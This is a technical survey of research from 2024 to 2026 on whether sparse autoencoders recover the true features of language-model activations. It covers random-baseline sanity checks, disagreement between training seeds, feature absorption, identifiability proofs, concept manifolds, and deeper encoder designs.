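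The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct may contain features that a larger dictionary would find, and may also contain things that no dictionary of sparse directions can represent. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error approached a level above zero as they added latents, and they suggest unstructured noise as one explanation.

### How many features there are

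If a language model has a definite set of features, a sufficiently large SAE should find them and then stop finding more. Bricken and colleagues saw no stopping point. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One was active mainly on letters, one on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more. In a larger one, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

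They call this feature splitting, and conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would yield an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. Cunningham and colleagues were less sure that there is one correct answer. When they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural number of active latents. Sharkey, who supervised that study, later judged that SAE latents are probably too fine-grained and do not match the features that matter most to the network's computation.

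Agreement between networks is some evidence that the latents are not arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and trained an SAE on its activations. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two models. This could partly reflect the text, since both models processed the same kind of data. As a control, they shuffled the weights of the first model and trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the latents from the unshuffled model reflect what it has learned, though *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported similar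 interpretability scores for random and trained transformers.

The loss cannot determine the right number of latents either. As Gao and colleagues note, an SAE with unlimited latents and $k = 1$ could give every possible activation vector its own latent. Its sparsity and reconstruction would be perfect, but it would be a lookup table, like the autoencoder that stores the number of each training example.

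## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders find the true features, 2025 and 2026

A dictionary of wrong directions might still reconstruct a language model's activations well, have readable latents and change the model's output in the expected way. In 2025 and 2026, researchers therefore repeated the usual measurements in settings where they knew the true features, or where the network had not learned any.

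### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to several altered versions. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another version was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, which should make the SAE's latents impossible to describe.

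A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each SAE. It then read text with some tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on them. Latents from the random transformers scored much closer to those from the trained transformers than to the control. The other standard measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar for the two kinds of transformer.

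A random transformer has learned nothing, so these readable latents can't be features it learned. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If a token's vector is $2d_1 + d_2$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $2Wd_1 + Wd_2$. The directions change, but the same two features are present with the same strengths, so an SAE may find them.

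The second explanation is that random layers create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs. The SAEs could describe the outputs with few latents almost as easily when the inputs were pure noise as when they were sparse. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

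One measurement did separate trained from random models. The researchers calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which measures how widely that activity is spread. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A latent tied to a single token can easily score well with a description such as "the word *lion*", whether or not the network has learned anything about lions.

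The first version of the paper concluded that SAEs might provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. A later version states more cautiously that SAEs trained on real models may well find learned features, but that a high average score is not enough to prove that they have. The experiment supports this narrower conclusion, since the entropy figures show that the two sets of latents differ.

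### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. They tried three versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: every latent has a random direction that training cannot change.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine when a latent is active are random, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.
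- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and compared them with ordinary SAEs. Explained variance is 1 if the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly and 0 if it always outputs the average. Sparse probing measures how well individual latents predict labelled concepts, and causal editing measures how precisely changing the latents alters one fact without affecting others.

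| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If these measures detected true features, the fully trained SAE should have scored much higher than the baselines. However, the baselines can still learn a good deal. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when to activate each latent. The soft-frozen latents may also have moved a long way towards real features, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The comparison therefore shows that the standard scores barely distinguish a rough dictionary from a fully trained one,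 but it does not show that the trained dictionary is no better than chance.

### Data with known features

To measure recovery directly, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each example had 20 active features on average, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. The test had 32 features per dimension, which is closer to the ratio of latents to dimensions in SAEs for language models than the two per dimension in Conjecture's 2022 recovery test.

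TopK and three other types of SAE were tested. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch, so one example can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains a nested series of dictionaries.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per example left training less room to find alternative solutions.

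In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

A rough calculation suggests why so much variance is easy to explain. For any point in a 100-dimensional space, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so using that direction removes about 12% of the squared error. Repeating the search on the remainder until 20 directions have been used removes roughly nine tenths of the squared error. An SAE's single encoding layer can't search like this, but evidently a dictionary can explain 67% of the variance without containing any true features.

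Better reconstruction can even accompany worse recovery. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with that of some latent.

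| Active latents allowed | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Each feature was active in 5% of the examples, so one or two were usually present at a time. An SAE with 13 active latents in an 8-dimensional space can reconstruct almost any point from almost any set of directions, and training does not favour the true ones. Of these four, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error was the worst at recovering the true features.

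### Training the same autoencoder twice

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features to compare with an SAE's latents, but researchers can check whether repeated training produces the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods paired it with the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

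Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. On average, however, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but no single SAE gives a complete list of the features the model uses.

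How much two SAEs agree depends on their design and training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement using L1 SAEs with fewer latents. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell when they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. They also warn that every SAE in a public collection for the Gemma models started from the same random seed, so agreement between those SAEs is not independent evidence.

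Part of the disagreement may arise because training stops when the loss levels off, which can be long before the dictionary settles. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The SAE's reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when two dictionaries from different seeds agreed no more than random ones would. Their agreement kept rising for over 1,000 epochs, until the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match in the other dictionary reached 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries.

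The latents that reappear also seem to matter more. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a larger study across seeds, models and types of SAE, reports that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. This is reassuring for someone who wants a summary of a layer, but less so for someone looking for a rare feature, which may appear in one training run and be missing from the next.

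Agreement between seeds wouldn't prove that the latents are true features either. With data like the coloured shapes described earlier, autoencoders trained from different seeds could all learn the same wrong latents, such as "red circle".

### Latents that match a feature and never respond to it

Bal's SAE with four active latents had a matching decoder direction for each of the 22 features. A match shows only that the decoder can add the feature to a reconstruction. The encoder determines whether the latent is active when the feature is present. To check this, Bal presented each feature alone 500 times, removed the matching latent's contribution and measured the change in the toy network's outputs.

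For most matches, removing the latent had the expected effect, typically changing the matched feature's output over 100 times as much as the average other output. But two latents were never active for the features they matched, and removing these latents had no effect, even though the cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998, ignoring sign.

The cause was that features 1 and 8 shared a dimension by pointing in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of $-0.9998$. One latent pointed along feature 1 and activated whenever that feature appeared. Because Bal's score ignored the sign, it also counted this latent as an almost perfect match for feature 8. But the latent's activation can't be negative, so it was inactive when feature 8 appeared. When Bal manually set the activation to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. The latent's direction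 could therefore be used to steer the network, even though the latent was useless for detecting feature 8.

Much of this result depends on ignoring the sign of the cosine. An ordinary cosine would show that the latent points in exactly the opposite direction from feature 8, and nobody would call it a match. If the SAE reconstructs inputs that contain only feature 8, other latents must be producing the reconstruction. The experiment is a good reason to check signs, and to run the encoder on examples of a concept before claiming to have a latent for it, which takes little effort.

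Bal's experiments don't support the abstract's claim that up to 77% of the features that passed the bar in a poorer SAE had latents that never responded. In that SAE, 17 of the 22 best-matching latents (77%) never responded, but only one of the 17 had a cosine above 0.90. When Bal repeated the analysis with a stricter computational set-up, 18 features passed and 3 of their latents never responded. In a small test on GPT-2, which used a bar of 0.5 and example sentences for 83 concepts, seven concepts passed and one of their latents never responded.

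### Splitting and absorption

A latent can also stay inactive because a more specific latent activates instead. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. One of their tests concerned words that begin with "a". The table shows how often some latents for one model were active on words with particular beginnings.

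| Size of SAE | What the latent stands for | Active on "ab-" | Active on "ap-" | Active on "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | begins with "a" | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | begins with "a" | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | begins with "ab" | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | begins with "ap" | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | begins with "as" | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the small SAE, one latent covers nearly all the words that begin with "a". The larger SAE also has latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which is an example of feature splitting. It still has a latent for "a", but that latent doesn't respond to most of the words that the more specific latents cover. Researchers call this absorption. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples of the "a" latent would think it worked, even though it misses three quarters of the words that begin with "ab".

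This is possible because the "ab" latent's direction is roughly 0.85 times a direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for "a". A single latent therefore supplies both pieces of information about a word like "about", and the SAE uses one fewer of its limited number of active latents.

In the largest SAEs, a latent that covered the "a" words reappeared. These SAEs also allowed 128 active latents instead of 32. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so the limit of 32 was probably the main cause. This may not hold everywhere, because according to Bal, an earlier study of absorption in language models found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

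### When two autoencoders must agree

The experiments show that SAEs only sometimes recover features. Several proofs from 2026 give conditions under which they should do so. Like the identifiability results for variational autoencoders, these proofs add assumptions that rule out the alternative solutions.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* concerns two SAEs trained separately on the same distribution of data, with at most $k$ active latents. Its main theorem assumes the following:

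1. *Good reconstruction.* Both SAEs reconstruct practically every input with a squared error of at most $\varepsilon$.
2. *Distinct directions.* Take all the latents that are active on either of two inputs. For any vector $v$ of activations on those latents, and a dictionary $D$,
$$(1-\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dv\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$
With perpendicular directions of length 1, $\delta$ would be 0.
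3. *Varied combinations.* For any latent, two inputs sometimes have that latent in common and no other. Any two latents also sometimes occur in separate inputs that have nothing in common.
4. *Varied strengths.* Within each combination, the activations vary freely over some range and don't keep fixed proportions.

The two SAEs therefore have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

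The first two assumptions work together, which is easiest to see when the two SAEs already share a dictionary. If both codes, $z$ and $z'$, reconstruct the input with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, their reconstructions are at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart, and the second assumption gives

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \le \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} .$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.5$, the value for two directions 60 degrees apart, and the inputs have length 1. With an error of 0.001, the codes can differ by at most 0.09. With an error of 0.166, they can differ by up to 1.15, which is more than the length of the input, so the bound barely constrains them.

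The paper also proves that for some dictionaries there are always two encoders that reconstruct equally well but activate different latents, so sharing a dictionary does not by itself guarantee the same latents. The point $(1.2, 2.6)$ in the earlier example of three directions in a plane is a small case of this.

The researchers tested several designs on artificial data with 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M. One design lets activations be negative. The full version also penalises dictionaries that violate the second assumption and computes the code in five steps instead of one. The table compares SAEs trained from different seeds. The overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

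| Data and SAE | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Artificial, full version | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia, negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia, full version | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the full version comes close to meeting the assumptions, and its SAEs agree almost perfectly. TopK does poorly there because some of the true features' values are negative, and TopK can't represent negative values. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, all the values were positive, so TopK did not have this problem.

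On Pythia, the errors are far too large for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. The full version has the best reconstruction but the lowest agreement. Its designers attribute this to the difficulty of training it, but another possible explanation is that the activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

### What the studied network has to preserve

An SAE can recover only the information that the studied network keeps in a recoverable form. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when classifiers trained with labels keep information in this form. They assume that some underlying variables determine both the input and, through a standard formula, the probability of each label. They also assume that training finds the best possible solution.

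Suppose the labels depend on $n'$ independent combinations of the variables. The first result is that if a layer has at least $n'$ units, the best network represents those combinations linearly. With fewer units, the best network generally distorts them nonlinearly, so a method that looks for directions cannot recover them.

A linear code can still mix the variables, and Zhou and Klindt describe two ways of separating them. In the complete case, there are exactly as many units as variables. If activations can't be negative and training penalises large ones, each unit in the best network follows exactly one variable. This happens because the variables are themselves positive. Suppose two independent variables each have a mean and a variance of 1. A unit that follows one of them has an average squared activation of 2. A unit that follows their sum, scaled to the same variance, has an average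 of 3, so penalising large activations favours the separate units.

In the sparse case, the labels may depend on fewer combinations of the variables than there are variables, so the units have to mix the variables. If few enough variables are active at once, the earlier uniqueness argument for sparse codes applies to the trained network's activations.

The proof doesn't include a method for finding the directions. In simulations built to meet the assumptions, a method that was given the directions recovered the variables almost perfectly. One that learned them, as an SAE does, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one variable was active at a time, and did worse as more were active. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap between their theory and practice is whether a true sparse process underlies real data.

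### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg start by assuming that such a process exists. They postulate that a model's representation of a text $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

where at most $K$ of the $M$ features are active at once, none is negative, and the directions are distinct in much the same sense as before. They call these features atomic and prove that no other dictionary is as efficient, provided that every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary that describes every text exactly must use more than $K$ features for some texts or contain more than $M$ directions. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active features for some text.

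The coloured shapes don't contradict this, because they don't meet the condition. No shape is both red and blue, and the strengths of colour and shape never vary separately. If those strengths varied separately, a single "red circle" latent could not reconstruct a strongly red but barely circular shape.

Real SAEs are probably smaller than the true dictionary, so the researchers also prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

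$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The theorem requires the right number of active latents, a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, and features that sometimes occur without each other. A small SAE should then find the commonest features, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones.

If the shares fall as the inverse square of a feature's rank, $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and only about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ features are guaranteed to appear. For 131,072 latents and $C = 1$, that is about 360 features. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger fraction than this.

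The theory makes predictions that could have failed, and the researchers tested three of them on the two text-embedding models:

- *Features in a small SAE should persist in larger ones.* About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE.
- *SAEs trained on different texts should share features.* Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
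- *Large SAEs should recover both broad and narrow features.* For word beginnings, places and species, latents fitted the categories best at the two largest sizes.

The first result is compatible with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so a small set of common features can be stable while many other latents change from run to run. The persistent features were more often the common ones, which supports this explanation. But a combination of features that occurs often in all the texts could also persist, so persistence is weaker evidence than a match with a known feature.

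For broad and narrow features, even the theory doesn't promise the right directions. Suppose "jazz" is active only when "music" is. Writing $z_m, a_m$ for music and $z_j, a_j$ for jazz, we have for any positive $\lambda$

$$z_m a_m + z_j a_j = (z_m + \lambda z_j)\,a_m + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_m).$$

Both sides use two latents, which are active on the same texts, but the jazz latent points in a different direction on each side. An SAE can therefore detect exactly when a feature is present without finding the direction that represents it, which researchers need if they want to steer the model.

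### Which experiments meet the assumptions

Few of the experiments meet all the conditions of these theorems. In Korznikov and colleagues' simplest test, the data were sparse sums with varied combinations and strengths, much as the theorems require, but the three types of SAE that failed left a third of the variance unexplained, so the guarantees did not apply to them. In the test with rare features, the SAEs found mainly the common ones, as the recovery principle would suggest. The formal guarantee didn't apply there either, because the SAEs explained only 71% of the variance. With as many latents as features, they could have explained all of it.

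Bal's toy network violates a different condition. It has two features in opposite directions, which add up to zero, so the directions are not distinct in the required sense. Zhou and Klindt, however, built their simulations to match their theory, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* likewise uses artificial data built to match its own.

Researchers can measure reconstruction error on real language models, and so far it is too high, but they can't check whether the activations are sums of a few fixed directions. If the models represent many concepts in some other way, better training will not make the theorems apply.

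### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts have another shape. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in some models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for days, colours, temperatures, ages and other concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The "manifolds" of the title are such curves and surfaces. Moving the activations gradually from the centre of one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

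An SAE can represent a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week, in two ways. The circle lies in a plane, so a small fixed group of latents that spans the plane can reproduce every point on it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. The strengths of these latents change continuously around the circle, and no latent stands for a particular day. Alternatively, the SAE can tile the circle with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. A latent for "Tuesday" is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show on its own that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

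Tiling produces splitting with no natural end. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, the $N$ latents have evenly spaced directions, and only the one nearest the input is active. The largest squared error is then $\sin^2(180°/N)$, which is 0.146 with 8 latents, 0.038 with 16 and 0.010 with 32. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger dictionary can always reduce it by dividing the circle more finely, and no number of latents is the correct one.

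There are seven distinct days of the week, but temperature varies continuously and has no correct dividing points. One SAE could divide it at 10 and 20 degrees and another at 15 and 25. Capture is also ambiguous, because the axes of a plane can rotate without changing the circle, just as in the linear autoencoders of 1989. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity could explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much it explains.

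The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama and counted how many latents they needed to reconstruct each curve. The number was far larger than the dimension of the space containing the curve. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The researchers call this mixture of overlapping latents "dilution". Dilution also makes steering with one latent unreliable, because moving the activations in a straight line takes them off the curve.

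Bhalla and colleagues sorted latents into groups by fitting a statistical model to which latents tended to be active together and which tended not to be. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not been looking for, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work. The researchers describe their method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

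### Discovering concepts that nobody specified

The group on scientific uncertainty is an example of what SAEs may still be good for. In their position paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that most of the disappointing results concern known concepts. In one study they review, a classifier trained on SAE latents did no better than one trained directly on the language model's activations across 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority.

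These tasks start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Someone who can collect labelled examples of basketball players has little need for a dictionary of unlabelled latents. The paper argues that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. One project trained SAEs on news headlines and congressional speeches to find which concepts predict how many readers click on a headline or which party a speaker belongs to. Another looked for the concepts that a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

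Most of the negative results above don't undermine the argument, because a suggested concept can be useful without being a true feature. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines expressing surprise attract more clicks, they can label new headlines for surprise and test the claim without the SAE, so it doesn't matter much that another seed might have led to a different hypothesis.

The random seed matters a great deal when researchers want to show that a model lacks a feature. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. But their results show that an SAE trained with one seed can miss interpretable features that an SAE trained with another seed finds, so failing to find a latent for deception is poor evidence that the model has no deception feature.

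## Deeper autoencoders for reading a network's activations, 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the SAEs described so far compute their code in one layer, which is faster than searching for the best code for each input, as sparse coding did in 1996. Researchers call this amortisation, because computation done once, during training, replaces a separate search for every later input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best sparse code and the one the encoder outputs. From 2024, researchers tried to close this gap with deeper encoders. Some then made the decoder deeper too, and in 2026 Anthropic built autoencoders from two language models, with English text as the code.

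### What one encoding layer cannot compute

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-layer encoder must leave a gap if there are more features than dimensions and it has to handle every combination of two or more active features. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

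If at most two latents are active and none is negative, each point has only one code. The first latent should output 1 for $d_1$ alone, and it should still output 1 when $d_2$ or $d_3$ is added. Since it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, its weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot d_1 = 1, \qquad w \cdot d_2 = 0, \qquad w \cdot d_3 = 0.$$

But the three directions add up to zero, so if the last two products are 0, the first must be 0 as well. No weights work. (A bias doesn't help, because the output has to be right at every strength of $d_1$.)

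The encoder therefore has to compromise. With $w = (1, 0)$, the latent is right for $d_1$ alone but outputs 0.5 for $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$. Doubling the weights corrects the pairs and makes the output for $d_1$ alone twice too large. One more layer solves the problem. For a point $(u, v)$, the correct value is

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + 0.58\,|v|), \qquad |v| = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-v),$$

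which is 1 for all three points and 0 for $d_2$, $d_3$ and their sum.

The general proof is similar. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the products of the $N$ weight vectors with the $N$ directions would have to form a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. That table has rank $N$, but vectors in $M$ dimensions can only produce a table of rank $M$ or less, so this is impossible when $N > M$.

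This is a worst-case result, because it requires exact recovery of every possible combination, including ones that never occur in the data. O'Neill and colleagues point out that one-layer encoders can recover most codes when the data follow a suitable random distribution and the weights start near the right values. The theorem therefore doesn't show how large the gap is in a language model. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that a deeper encoder closes the gap only if training succeeds.

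The tests used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. When the encoders were trained on the true codes, the codes from an encoder with a hidden layer had a correlation with the true ones about 0.1 higher than those from a one-layer encoder. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, an iterative search produced codes more than 10% better than the SAE's, while the deeper encoder's codes were only slightly better than the SAE's.

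O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents and a linear decoder. A language model described 500 random latents from each encoder. The last column gives the median F1 score for using these descriptions to predict when each latent is active.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active latents | Dead latents | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
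| One layer | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative search | 0.070 | about 19 | none | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer improved everything except the share of dead latents. This weakens one argument for simple encoders, that a more powerful encoder might extract features the language model can't access and nobody can read. The latents were easier to describe, but these scores don't show whether the language model uses them.

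It is less clear that closing the gap caused the improvement. If it had, the iterative search should also have scored well, since it recovered the codes best on artificial data. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the search's poor score to inadequate tuning and say that the deeper encoder's advantage still needs an explanation.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, took a different route to a deeper encoder. They built an SAE around matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993 that works as follows:

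1. Start with the whole input as the remainder.
2. Find the dictionary direction that has the largest product with the remainder, and activate its latent by that amount.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Each repetition acts as another layer. The encoder has no weights of its own, because it uses the decoder's directions.

An earlier example used the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(1.2, 1.6)$ is twice the third direction, and its dot products with the three directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. An encoder that keeps the two largest activates the third latent at 2.0 and the second at 1.6, although only the third feature is present. Matching pursuit activates the third latent first and subtracts its contribution from the input. The remainder is zero, so the second latent stays off.

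Training can partly correct the one-step encoder by changing its weights. But Costa and colleagues explain that choosing all latents in one step is guaranteed to work only when the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular, so SAEs that do this tend to learn dictionaries of that kind. Related concepts, however, may well have overlapping directions.

Matching pursuit also makes mistakes, because it never revises a choice. The input $(1.2, 2.6)$ is the second direction plus twice the third. The algorithm picks the correct latents, but it activates the third at 2.8 instead of 2 and then the second at 0.36 instead of 1. None of the three directions can reduce the remaining error.

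Costa and colleagues tested the method directly on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 latents and ten steps. It reconstructed the images better than four types of one-layer SAE with the same number of active latents. The directions in its dictionary overlapped more, but those it used for any single image overlapped less. The latents with the highest average activation looked like complete digits and tended to be used first, while later steps added individual pen strokes.

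That order is appealing because it resembles describing something first by its kind and then by its details, but the researchers identified the "digits" by eye and did not compare the latents with the labels. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), applies the method to larger networks and reports hierarchical features that standard SAEs missed. It presents matching pursuit as a tool for concepts organised hierarchically, not as a superior SAE, and warns that the method may suit other data badly. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) lists as an open problem which search algorithms could handle the computation for tens of millions of latents.

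### Nonlinear layers on both sides

Matching pursuit and the encoder with a hidden layer both leave the decoder linear. In February 2025, a researcher new to interpretability made the decoder deeper as well and called the model a deep SAE. Its encoder passes the activations through one or two ordinary ReLU layers before the wide sparse layer, and its decoder has the same layers in reverse order. The design is similar to the deep autoencoders of 2006, except that the code in the middle is wide and sparse.

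The input was the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a vector of 768 numbers. In a first comparison, with 12,288 latents, a deep SAE reconstructed the activations better than a shallow one with the same number of active latents. This was expected, because a deep SAE can compute more functions.

The main experiment compared three sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with 24,576 latents, 128 of them active at a time. One was shallow, one had an extra layer of 1,536 units on each side of the sparse layer, and one had two extra layers on each side, of 1,536 and 3,072 units. Language models wrote descriptions of the latents, then used the descriptions to predict whether a latent was active in a piece of text, and on which words. The deep SAEs scored slightly higher than the shallow one on the first task and no lower on the second. The example latents responded to expressions of time, requests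 and refusals, physical sensations, and the word "the".

The researcher found this surprising. If superposition fully explains why SAEs work, a language model's features are directions, and a single layer can separate them. More nonlinear layers should then mix the features again and make the latents harder to interpret. That didn't happen, so the researcher suggested that something else might contribute to the success of SAEs. Perhaps people find sparse descriptions easy to understand.

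The argument is weaker for the encoder than for the decoder. The theorem on the amortisation gap shows that a one-layer encoder cannot fully separate features in superposition, so a deeper encoder should help even if superposition explains everything. A benefit from a nonlinear decoder is harder to explain by superposition alone.

The researcher also offered an explanation that assumes only superposition. The extra encoder layers might group features that often occur together, and the extra decoder layers might separate them again. The deep latents would then be coarser versions of ordinary SAE latents. One could check this by testing whether a few shallow latents predict when each deep latent is active, but the published experiments don't do this.

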